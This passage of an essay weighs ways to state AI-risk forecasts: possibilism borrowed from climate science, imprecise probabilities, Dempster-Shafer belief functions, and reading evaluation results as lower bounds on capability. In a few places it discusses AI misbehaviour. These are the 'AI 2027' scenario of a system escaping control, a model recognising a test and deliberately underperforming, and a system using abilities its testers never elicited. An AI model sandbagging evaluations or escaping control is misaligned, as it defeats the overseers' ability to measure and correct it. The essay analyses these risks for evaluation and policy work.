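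In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan placed this view on a chart in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The axes are how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. The three researchers want to take both seriously. Someone who considers only the technology might expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, while someone who considers only the obstacles might answer only that clinical trials take years. The researchers would also ask how to make trials faster.

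They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which is sensible because the result could soon be out of date.

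All of this requires judgments about the future, though not a probability of extinction. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organizational change to set the pace, and expect capable models to remain widely available. If either expectation is wrong, resilience may look much less attractive compared with restrictions. The 2024 essay also predicted that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a comparison of two probabilities without a number for either.

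The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that choosing policies for "a range of futures" requires deciding which futures belong in the range and how much each should count. Hickman asked them which range they meant. They say a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, which gives that one future a great deal of weight. This requirement rules out any policy that would be a waste in that future, however many lives it would save in the others. They can defend this as a principle about liberty, with the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Their critics can answer that the people who would bear the harm from an unrestricted system haven't agreed to it either.

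Often, though, a rough judgment is enough. If a safeguard is justified whenever the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is above 0.01%, both the skeptics at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20% should support it. One skeptic in the study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. The disagreement matters for measures that are justified only above, say, 2%, and a halt to AI development could well be one of them. For those, a government has to decide which group's estimate to act on.

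## The case for reading forecasts as statements of what is possible

A possibilist would question whether either group's estimate should count as a probability. Possibilists think that forecasters who can't check their methods can often show that something could happen, but not how likely it is. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921 between risk, where we know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where we don't. Philosophers have worked out the possibilist view most fully for climate models. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz treats the global climate as a case of uncertainty and asks how scientists can justify claims about what is possible, including the worst case.

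### What a spread of results shows

Climate modelers can't build up a track record as weather forecasters do, because they simulate conditions nobody has observed and replace each model long before the decades it describes have passed. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, conclude that nobody can meaningfully calibrate these models for most of what planners want to know, such as rainfall in a particular region.

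Researchers often run many versions of a model and look at the spread of results. In one experiment, 408 versions of a climate model simulated a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Winter precipitation around the Mediterranean fell by up to 28% in some versions and rose by up to 20% in others. Most results lay well inside that range, but the most common results aren't necessarily the most probable.

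But how common a result is depends partly on arbitrary choices. One setting that researchers vary is how fast ice falls through clouds. Suppose the plausible speeds run from 1 to 10. If researchers spread their versions evenly over those speeds, about 9% of the versions will have a speed below 1.8. If they spread them evenly over the time the ice takes to fall, which is proportional to 1 divided by the speed, about half will. The two sets of results could have very different peaks, even though the range of plausible speeds is the same.

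Using models from different research centers doesn't solve the problem, because modelers read the same textbooks, copy each other's successes and face the same limits on computing power. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, gives an example of an error that models shared. Around 2010, the leading models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a large system of ocean currents, only by adding about ten times as much fresh water as scientists thought had caused past collapses. If all those models agreed that the currents would survive the century, their agreement would be weak evidence, and adding another model with the same fault would only make it look stronger.

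Stainforth and colleagues argue that giving more weight to the models that best match past observations doesn't help much either. If one model's rainfall is five standard errors from the observed figure and another's is seven, both are wrong about rainfall, and the smaller error is no reason to trust the first model's forecast.

Stainforth and colleagues therefore treat the results as possibilities, and call the range from −28% to 20% a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". A planner shouldn't ignore anything inside the range, but the true change could lie outside it, and testing more versions will probably widen it. Even then, researchers will have varied only the things they thought of varying. Stainforth and colleagues compare this to someone from Spain who visits South Africa and expects different speed limits, but doesn't expect people to drive on the left.

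The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has tried to allow for such errors without giving up probabilities. In 2013 it described ranges that covered 90% of model results as only "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66%. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues object in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections* that experts have no principled way to decide how large this correction should be. They would prefer forecasters to give a probability distribution only if they have repeatedly checked it against new data or can derive it from extremely well-confirmed theory. They say forecasters who give one anyway should at least warn that it is unreliable to an unknown degree.

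### What "possible" means

Calling something possible still makes a claim about the world. *Philosophical reflections on climate model projections* (2012) uses the example of a 2 to 11 degree range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Anyone who tells planners not to neglect that range implies that the real climate could respond that way. How much do they need to know before they can say so?

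On the usual view, a claim that something is possible needs very little support. The standard definition counts something as epistemically possible if what we know does not exclude it. But scientists often seem to demand more. In 2016, two researchers used a model of the Antarctic ice to argue that the continent could add more than a meter to sea levels by 2100, partly because tall ice cliffs might collapse after losing the floating ice that supports them. Nobody had ruled out such a rise beforehand, so by the standard definition it was already possible and the researchers had nothing left to show.

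In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav (2023) points out that critics of the forecast also argued about whether it was possible. Earlier work had assumed that cliffs taller than about 90 meters would collapse. A team of critics calculated that if the floating ice took days or weeks to disappear, only cliffs taller than about 540 meters would collapse. Other scientists treated this result as a reason to doubt that anyone had shown the forecast to be possible, although it didn't prove the forecast false.

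The standard definition also counts too many things as possible. A six-year-old may be unable to rule out that the six-year-old next door hacks into her offline computer game every night and improves the graphics. She knows so little about hacking that we learn nothing from this about what could happen. A government that tried to take every such possibility seriously would have too many to list.

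Betz's definition is much stricter, since it requires a possibility to be consistent with everything we know. Climate models seem to fail this test because they contain assumptions that scientists know to be false. Betz instead asks whether a model is an "imperfect credible world", meaning that its relevant results would also follow from some description of the world that contradicts nothing we know. For example, a model with unrealistic clouds might still show that a change in rainfall is possible if a description with realistic clouds would produce the same change. Betz doubts that scientists can usually show that a model meets this condition, and Katzav replies that nobody has the data or computing power to check a forecast against everything we know.

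Katzav's own definition lies between these two. A claim is possible if we don't know it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures "the basic way things are" in its field, meaning the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms at work. To establish that something is possible, a scientist has to show that circumstances and mechanisms like those could bring it about.

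Research on ice ages illustrates the standard. In 1980, two scientists used a two-equation model to predict that, without human influence, the climate would cool for another 23,000 years, but they didn't conclude that the real climate could do this. According to Katzav, scientists didn't accept that human emissions could delay the next ice age until models that included the atmosphere, oceans and ice sheets had simulated the delay. The simple models had made the idea more plausible but hadn't established that it was possible.

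### Degrees of possibility

Possibility theory, a branch of mathematics, gives each outcome a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and at least one outcome must get a 1. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two numbers, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up. Rain and no rain tomorrow can both have a possibility of 1. If ten models all show that a result is fully possible, its possibility is still 1. This keeps agreement between models that share errors from creating false confidence, but it also discards the evidence from agreement between models that don't.

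Some researchers interpret these numbers as upper probabilities, meaning the highest chance the evidence allows. In 2017, Le Cozannet and colleagues started from an IPCC judgment that, with high emissions, sea levels had at least a 66% chance of rising by between 0.52 and 0.98 meters by 2100. They gave that range a possibility of 1 and every other rise a possibility of 0.34 or less, because at most 34% of the probability remained.

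Katzav objects that this brings back the probabilities that possibilists distrust. The resulting advice is also odd. He uses numbers between 0 and 1 for outcomes that planners may not need to act on, but no coastal planner should ignore a danger with a chance of up to 34%. A lower cutoff would still mix up two kinds of danger. Geologists know that supervolcanoes rarely erupt, so they can give a low probability for an eruption this century. Nobody knows whether the Antarctic cliffs can collapse in the way the 2016 study described. A subjectivist could reply that both dangers have probabilities and that the volcano's is just more resilient.

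Possibilities can also be more or less remote. *A possibilistic epistemology of climate modeling* (2022) proposes asking whether a model's result is fully possible and, if so, how remote it is. Katzav suggests, for example, that a three-term American presidency became less remote when Donald Trump began a second term. A remote possibility is something we know could happen but think is far from how things are now, whereas we aren't sure that something only partially possible could happen at all.

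Katzav admits that nobody has turned remoteness into a formal measure. Subjectivists will suspect that "less remote" just means "more probable". A planner could try to keep the two separate by ranking possibilities according to how much present circumstances would have to change, but would then need a way to compare one large change with several small ones.

### Dethier's objections

Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, accepts that some climate results may show only what is possible, but thinks possibilists haven't justified reading climate models this way in general. All scientific models contain false assumptions, yet astronomers can learn how fast planets move from models that treat each planet as a single point. Climate models going back to the 1970s have also predicted quite well how much the planet would warm as greenhouse gases increased. Dethier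 would decide case by case how far to trust the models, and would keep the probabilities at least until the end of a calculation, just as scientists round only their final answer because rounding at every step could make it badly wrong.

Possibilism also seems to conflict with successful science. To find out how much of the past warming humans caused, researchers use an equation of roughly this form:

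Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + υ

Y is the observed change in temperature, each X is the pattern one cause would produce, each β is how much that cause contributed, and υ is natural variation. The pattern for greenhouse gases, for example, is warming at the surface and cooling in the upper atmosphere. These patterns usually come from climate models. If the models showed only what is possible, researchers could conclude only that humans might have caused the warming, but the evidence supports a much stronger claim.

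Dethier's last complaint is that possibilists throw away information about extremes. Even if model results were a fair random sample, it would take 14 models to have about an even chance of getting one of the most extreme 5% of outcomes. Someone who fits a probability distribution to the results can widen it to allow for extremes that a list of the results would probably miss.

Katzav replied in 2025 that Dethier had misread the argument. Possibilists distrust models because scientists usually can't tell what a model's successes and failures imply for its other forecasts, not merely because models simplify. To find out how a model's error about ocean currents affects its rainfall forecasts, scientists would need a good way to simulate both, and the models are their main tool for that. Similarly, a model's good record on global temperature gives them little reason to trust its forecast of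 whether the Atlantic circulation will collapse.

On extremes, Katzav answers that possibilists can look beyond the models. For example, they can list the collapse of ice cliffs as a partial possibility even if no standard model includes it. Dethier prefers to treat the real climate as one more draw from the same population as the models, but Katzav is right that this would fail if all the models shared an error. Still, adding possibilities that the models leave out works only for dangers someone has thought of, and Katzav doesn't claim to have proved that the resulting range would be reliable.

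The paper doesn't answer the objection about past warming, which seems to me the strongest of the three against a general rule.

Possibilists could limit their view to forecasts, but Dethier notes that scientists also use studies of past warming to estimate future warming, so forecasts are hard to separate from those studies.

### "AI 2027" as a possibility

None of these philosophers is writing about AI, so applying their ideas to it is an analogy. But AI forecasters share sources of error, because they extrapolate from many of the same test results.

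The best-known AI scenario is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In their story, a fictional American company builds a system in early 2027 that programs better than any human. The company uses it to speed up AI research, with each system helping to build a better one. By autumn, the company's staff have evidence that their latest system is working against them. The story has two endings. The company either races on and AI eventually kills almost everyone, or the company slows down and people keep control.

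The authors presented the story as their best guess at the time and published dated forecasts with it. A possibilist would set the dates aside and focus on the central claim, roughly that AI could automate AI research, improve very quickly as a result and escape human control. By the standard definition, this is possible because nobody has ruled it out, but so are countless other stories. Betz's definition would require it to fit everything we know, including how fast factories can make chips. Katzav's would require its defenders to show that something like today's companies, computers and training methods could bring it about.

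Critics could show that part of the story is impossible either by waiting or by finding a step that can't work. If 2027 ends without a superhuman programmer, the story as written is false, but the same events could still happen later. By September 2027 in the story, AI has sped up progress in algorithms research about 50-fold, even though the company is short of computing power for experiments. If some share of the work can't be sped up at all, the overall speedup can't exceed 1 divided by that share. A 50-fold speedup therefore requires the share to be 2% or less, and if experiments took up a fixed 10%, the limit would be tenfold. But measuring today's share wouldn't prove the speedup impossible, because better AI researchers might learn as much from fewer experiments.

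That kind of criticism is possible only because the story is detailed. The detail also lets readers check whether the story's steps fit together. For example, a company might have enough chips to run huge experiments or to serve millions of customers, but not both, and a list of separate possibilities would hide that conflict.

Detail makes a story less probable, however. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of all 20 is about 12%. Readers tend to find detailed stories more probable. In a study that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union for any reason, and a similar group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a higher probability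 than the first.

Critics can wrongly dismiss a whole scenario because one detail is wrong. In "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal an AI model. If that never happened, AI might still automate research and escape control. The scenario's two endings can also mislead readers by looking like the full range of outcomes. They share every assumption up to the autumn of 2027, so they cover only a small part of what could happen.

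### An official set of scenarios

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published four scenarios for AI to 2030. Progress stalls in one, slows in another, continues at its recent pace in a third and accelerates in the last. The scenarios mainly describe what AI systems could do by 2030, with much less plot than "AI 2027".

A reader of all four is less likely to mistake any one of them for a prediction. But the reader may still infer that each has a 25% chance, or that the middle two are the most likely, and the format supports neither conclusion. The set also covers a wide range of speeds but omits other differences that matter to governments. In the RAND scenario described earlier, AI progresses rapidly inside laboratories but has little immediate effect on the economy, which a minister who planned only around the speed of AI progress could miss.

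Broad scenarios are also harder to rule out. The models released in 2026 have already ruled out "stalls" if it means that the systems of 2030 will be no better than those of 2025. But if it means that progress stops at some point before 2030, it remains possible until nearly the end of the decade. Critics can test more of "AI 2027", although the OECD's scenarios cover more futures for planners to prepare for.

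### Where the comparison with climate fails

Katzav thinks the best climate models can show what is possible, despite their errors, because they are built around known physics, including the equations for moving fluids and the first law of thermodynamics. When such a model simulates a drought, that is some reason to think the real climate could produce a similar one.

AI forecasters have trends in computing power and test scores, but no well-confirmed theory of how those trends lead to automated research, let alone to a loss of human control. By Katzav's standard, "AI 2027" looks more like the two-equation model of the ice ages than like a full climate model. The forecast describes a mechanism that might work and makes that mechanism more plausible, but doesn't establish that it could happen.

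This standard may be too strict for a new technology, because a government that waited for a theory of AI might get one too late. Betz would also tell policymakers about possibilities that scientists have described but neither confirmed nor refuted, as long as the scientists labeled them that way. That seems a better fit for AI, although the list would be long. Some claims also have support that doesn't depend on a theory of AI. The human brain is a physical system that does intellectual work, so it's reasonable to think that a machine could do the same work someday, though this doesn't show that one could by 2027.

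The comparison also fails in a way that favors probabilities, because next year's test scores will be known soon enough that AI forecasters could eventually check such forecasts as often as Katzav and colleagues require. Possibilism is more convincing for claims about events such as the loss of human control.

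## The case for stating a range instead of one number

A forecaster may know enough about the risk of losing human control of AI to rule out some probabilities, but not enough to settle on one. She can then state a range, such as 5% to 40%. If someone pressed her for a single number, she could say 20%, but she would be making up the extra precision.

Researchers call such a range an imprecise probability, a term that the statistician Peter Walley did much to popularize in a 1991 book. Walley studied ranges whose ends are prices. Our forecaster would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if humans lose control, and would sell one for 40 cents or more. At prices in between, she would neither buy nor sell, and this gap is compatible with the Dutch book argument.

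The philosopher Isaac Levi says that someone can think clearly about the evidence and conclude that a single number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). He distinguished this from not knowing one's own mind. More thought wouldn't help her settle on a number, because the evidence doesn't support one.

### What one number leaves out

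Suppose you have watched one coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses, and you know nothing about a second coin. A subjectivist might give both a 50% chance of heads. With ranges, you would give the first coin about 50% and the second 0 to 100%.

Ranges can justify preferring to bet on the first coin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Subjectivists can say that the first 50% is more resilient, but the entry points out that resilience doesn't justify the preference. Ranges can also explain both of the common choices with Ellsberg's urn, where the chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of black is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A cautious person who compares only the lower ends will choose red over black (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3).

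Sometimes a range follows from precise numbers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI systems will be able to break into old hospital software by 2030, and a 70% chance that most hospitals will still be using it then. The chance of both is between 30% and 60%. It must be at least 30% because the two figures add up to 130%, and it can't exceed the smaller figure. In general, if two events have probabilities p and q, the chance of both lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. Multiplying the two figures gives 42%, but that is the chance of both only if the events are independent. They may not be, since hospitals might replace their software faster if AI systems could break into it.

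Wilson and colleagues suggest ranges for AI evaluations too. An evaluator might say that a model has a chance of "between 25% and 50%" of producing inaccurate information, instead of a 40% chance. They compare the lower end to the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses, and the upper end to the chance of getting heads in one toss.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, derives a range from what the evidence supports. It lets people give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, imagines a detective who knows only that the culprit is twice as likely to be a man as a woman. The detective can give 2/3 of the weight to the male suspects as a group and 1/3 to the women, without deciding how much to give each suspect.

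In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) applies the theory to AI catastrophes. Lohn describes a state of knowledge with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that something will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). In the brief's die example, we have seen three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank, so the numbers for rolling a star are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, or 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against (1 − N), or 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, is the ignorance.

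In another of Lohn's examples, Mrs. Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her accusation supports an 80% belief in his guilt, but it doesn't support a 20% belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right man. The triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2], and his guilt is 100% plausible.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This takes little effort and seems useful to me. A forecast of 25%, like the median of the concerned group in the study described earlier, could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0] or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the numbers are the weight for a catastrophe, the weight against one, and the weight left uncommitted. An expert with the first set of numbers knows everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe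 fairly unlikely, while an expert with the second knows almost nothing, and for her a catastrophe is 99.7% plausible (0.001 + 0.996).

### Turning a triplet into a probability

To get 25% from both triplets, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides C by C + N. For the die, this gives (1/6)/(3/6), or 1/3, as before. But a footnote in the brief describes ignorance as effectively a starting assumption of 50%. That suggests splitting the ignorance equally between "star" and "blank", which gives 1/6 + 3/12, or 5/12.

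The two methods give the same answer when there is no ignorance, so [0.25, 0.75, 0] gives 25% either way. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], division gives 25% and equal splitting gives about 50%. Division requires assuming that the unknown 99.6% resembles the known 0.4%, and equal splitting requires assuming that it is evenly balanced. The evidence supports neither assumption. Division also gives a probability of 100% when there is some evidence for something and none against it, even when almost everything is unknown, as in [0.001, 0, 0.999].

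The choice of method affects Lohn's claim that the skeptics and the concerned group could have had the same belief in catastrophe despite forecasts 250 times apart. The skeptics' triplet might have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Division gives 0.1% and 25%, as in the study, but equal splitting gives about 25% and 50%, which is only a twofold gap. Lohn presents the shared belief as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the groups' arguments suggest that their beliefs differed. To find out, someone would have to ask each group at least one more question, such as how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, because a single probability isn't enough to determine a triplet.

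### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Evidence theory treats them as independent sources and multiplies:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

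Dempster's rule discards the contradictory 0.29 and scales up the rest to sum to 1. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32. Dempster's rule therefore suits sources that can't really contradict each other, such as two garbled copies of one message, while Yager's suits experts who may disagree because neither knows enough.

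The difference can be much larger. In an example from Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumor. Because the tumor is the only diagnosis they share, Dempster's rule gives it a belief of 1, or complete certainty. Yager's rule gives it a belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

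Lohn's other methods give more answers for the experts at 15% and 20%. The last row of the table uses logarithmic pooling, which he suggests for experts who have read the same evidence. This method multiplies the square roots of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| What the analyst assumes | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence; the rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
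| Separate evidence; the rest is certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Separate evidence; the rest is certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Same evidence; the rest is certainty against | Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming, but people who combine ordinary probabilities face a similar choice. Averaging 15% and 20% gives 17.5%, while treating them as independent evidence gives 4.2%, the same result as Dempster's rule. An analyst can often justify a choice by finding out whether the experts relied on the same studies.

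A more serious problem is that 4.2% may be wrong even when the experts are independent. Suppose both started from a shared estimate of 10%, then each found separate evidence that raised one estimate to 15% and the other to 20%. Combining the evidence should raise the estimate further, to about 28% by ordinary probability. Dempster's rule gives 4.2% because it treats every figure below 50% as evidence against.

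Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, trace many of the problems with Dempster-Shafer theory to a confusion between two kinds of belief. A belief can be a conclusion, which people update when they learn something, or a summary of one body of evidence, which they can combine with another. Dempster's rule makes sense only for combining summaries of evidence. An expert's forecast of catastrophe is normally a conclusion that already includes her starting assumptions, so the rule doesn't normally apply to it.

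### Pearl's criticism

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of evidence theory, praising it for offering "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But Pearl says in the next sentence of that abstract (*Reasoning with Belief Functions*, 1990) that the available methods for turning evidence into beliefs that can guide decisions make no use of this richness.

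Pearl's main objection is that belief measures the chance that the evidence proves a claim, but people usually want to know the chance that the claim is true. A technician deciding whether to replace a part wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, even if other explanations remain possible. Pearl accepts that the chance of proof is sometimes the right thing to ask about, for example when a builder wants to know how likely shortages are to force a change of design.

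He also uses an old puzzle about three prisoners. One of Art, Bob and Carl will hang, and each has a 1/3 chance of being the one. Art asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will go free, and the jailer names Bob. If Carl is going to hang, the jailer had to name Bob. If Art is going to hang, the jailer could have named either man, and Art doesn't know how he would choose. If the jailer would always choose Bob in that case, Art's chance of hanging is now 1/2. If he would always choose Carl, Art's chance is 0, because the jailer would name Bob only if Carl were going to hang. Art's evidence therefore supports a range from 0 to 1/2.

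Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, even though the theory is supposed to represent ignorance. It would also have given 1/2 if the jailer had said "Carl", so belief in Art's death rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the jailer says. Someone who set prices by these figures would sell a $1 ticket on Art's death for 33 cents and buy it back for 50 cents after either answer, a sure loss of 17 cents.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer replies that the puzzle began as one about ordinary probability, and that nobody can safely update on information without some account of how it reached them. He also denies that belief is a lower bound on some true probability. If witnesses like Betty are right 90% of the time and she says a tree fell on your car, you have a 90% reason to believe it, and he sees no need to add an unknown true probability.

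In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl replies with an example in which a thousand jailers who know nothing about each other all say "Bob". Most people would suspect that none of them could say "Carl" because Carl is the one to hang. The belief-function analysis still gives Art 1/2. I think Pearl's objection succeeds, at least as a warning against feeding many experts' triplets into the rule without asking how the experts formed their views.

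### When evidence widens a range

The prisoner example also shows a problem for imprecise probabilities. Art began with a chance of exactly 1/3 and ended with a range from 0 to 1/2, and the range would have been the same if the jailer had said "Carl". Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this dilation, which means that the new range is wider than the old one and contains it, whatever the person learns.

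The philosopher Roger White made a more extreme case famous. A friend picks a statement you know nothing about. She writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She then paints over the coin's original markings and tosses it, and it lands with the statement facing up. Before you looked, you gave heads a 50% chance. Now you know the coin landed heads only if the statement is true. Since you have no idea whether it is, your range for heads runs from 0 to 100%. The range would have been the same if the denial had landed facing up.

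It seems odd that looking at the coin could leave you knowing so much less. One reply is that the writing is evidence. If you were 90% sure of the statement, seeing it face up should make you 90% sure of heads. People with different opinions about the statement would all start at 50% and then disagree after seeing the coin, without anyone making a mistake. The two final ranges also differ in a way that their ends don't show, because if you later learned that the statement was true, you would conclude "heads" in one case and "tails" in the other.

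These replies explain why the range widens, but not what to do about it. Dilation casts some doubt on the usual principle that free information can't be expected to make a decision worse. Smith argues that belief functions avoid dilation, but as Art's case shows, they can do so by producing a number that the evidence doesn't support. Gong and Meng find that choosing an updating rule amounts to choosing an assumption about the missing information, so changing the rule doesn't remove the need for an assumption.

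A milder version could easily arise in AI testing. Suppose evaluators have good reason to think there is a 30% chance that a new model can carry out a dangerous task, and the model fails their test. That would be reassuring if it had tried its best, but it may have recognized the test and held back. If the evaluators know nothing about how often capable models do that, the chance that this one is capable could now be anywhere from 0 to 30%. Competent evaluators could therefore report a wider range after a failure than before the test. This isn't full dilation, because a pass would have settled the question.

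### Where the ends come from

If the evidence is too weak to justify choosing 20% over 21%, it is probably also too weak to justify choosing 5% over 4% as the lower end of a range. Shafer notes that it may be easier to turn a vague guess into one precise number than into a whole family of them. A forecaster could give a range for each end, but the ends of those ranges would raise the same problem.

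A forecaster who starts with the widest possible range, 0 to 100%, can't narrow it with any evidence short of proof. That range includes the view that the event is certain not to happen, and someone who holds that view will explain away any such evidence. The same is true of the view that the event is certain to happen. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise probabilities avoids it, and Walley thought that starting with ranges just short of the widest could work.

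Ranges can be updated on new evidence, but the result depends heavily on where their ends start. Suppose a forecaster starts with 1% to 99% and finds three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Her lower end rises to 91%. If it had started at 0.01%, it would have risen only to 9%. She had little basis for choosing between those two starting points.

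The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical reply is to use only as much detail as the job requires. Someone predicting the tides has to include the moon's gravity, but someone aiming a cannon can leave it out. Similarly, a range may describe a forecaster's knowledge well enough even if its ends are rough. This seems right, and some ranges have exact ends, such as those set by the contents of Ellsberg's urn, the visible sides of the die, and the two hospital figures. Nothing comparable sets the ends of "between 5% and 40%" for the loss of human control, so the forecaster should at least explain why she excluded 4% and 41%.

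Ranges also weaken the incentive for honesty that Brier wanted. Under his rule for scoring probabilities, a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting what she believes. Mathematicians have proved that no rule that scores a range with a single number can guarantee this. A forecaster who always says "0 to 100%" is never wrong, so any score has to depend on how wide her range is as well as whether it is right.

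A range doesn't always lead to a decision either. *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* (Strat, 1990) notes that when information is insufficient, no theory can recommend an action without a further assumption. The directors in the earlier example should buy their safeguards if the chance of an accident is above 2%. They should therefore buy them if the range is 5% to 40%, but a range of 1% to 40% leaves the decision open because it includes chances below 2%. A forecaster who gave a range because her evidence was thin may not be able to tell them whether the lower end is 1% or 5%.

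## The case for reading test results as bounds on what a system can do

Tests of existing AI systems can often establish a minimum for what a system can do without establishing a maximum. If a system breaks into a practice computer network on its own, it can break into at least that network. If it fails, the testers have learned only that it didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a system's full ability, which includes writing prompts, supplying tools and training the system further on the task.

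Test results can be read as bounds because a success is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one. A regulator can often act on a success alone. If the rules require tighter security for any model that can break into a company's network, one genuine break-in is enough to apply them, even if nobody knows what else the model can do. A failure can justify relaxing the rules only if the testers can show that they would have found the ability if the model had it.

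### Why a failure shows less than a success

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations give lower bounds on ability, while safety claims usually need upper bounds. For example, a developer who says a model is too weak to help with an attack is claiming that its ability is below some level.

The main example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. Another team then gave the same model a different scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and see the results. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who read the original 5% as the most the model could do was wrong by a factor of 20, though the first testers hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

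Barnett and Thiergart don't think more thorough testing can solve this, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. Even a model that fails every part of a task might learn the missing skill from material in its prompt.

The problem is smaller for misuse by people, because testers need to find only what attackers could find. Testers may also have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose those advantages if someone steals or publishes the model, and testers may never match the resources of a hostile state. Matching human attackers isn't enough if the worry is a system that acts against its developers' wishes, because the system might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit.

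Some developers hope that milder "precursor" abilities will appear before dangerous ones and give them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap could be too short, or that the two could arrive together. A better scaffold, for instance, might enable both at once.

### How much elicitation changes results

Barnett and Thiergart thought that later systems might depend less on scaffolds, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for stronger models, but the results didn't support this. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. The 28-point gap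 excludes runs affected by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. One scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

Other comparisons showed smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of scaffold changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task as others. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that these two specialized coding tools did no better than METR's own scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A tester with a decent scaffold may therefore gain little from switching, at least for programming.

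The number of tokens that testers allow can matter more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 50 million tokens per hacking task instead of 2.5 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, this raised the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, measured at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. No model finished one exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound.

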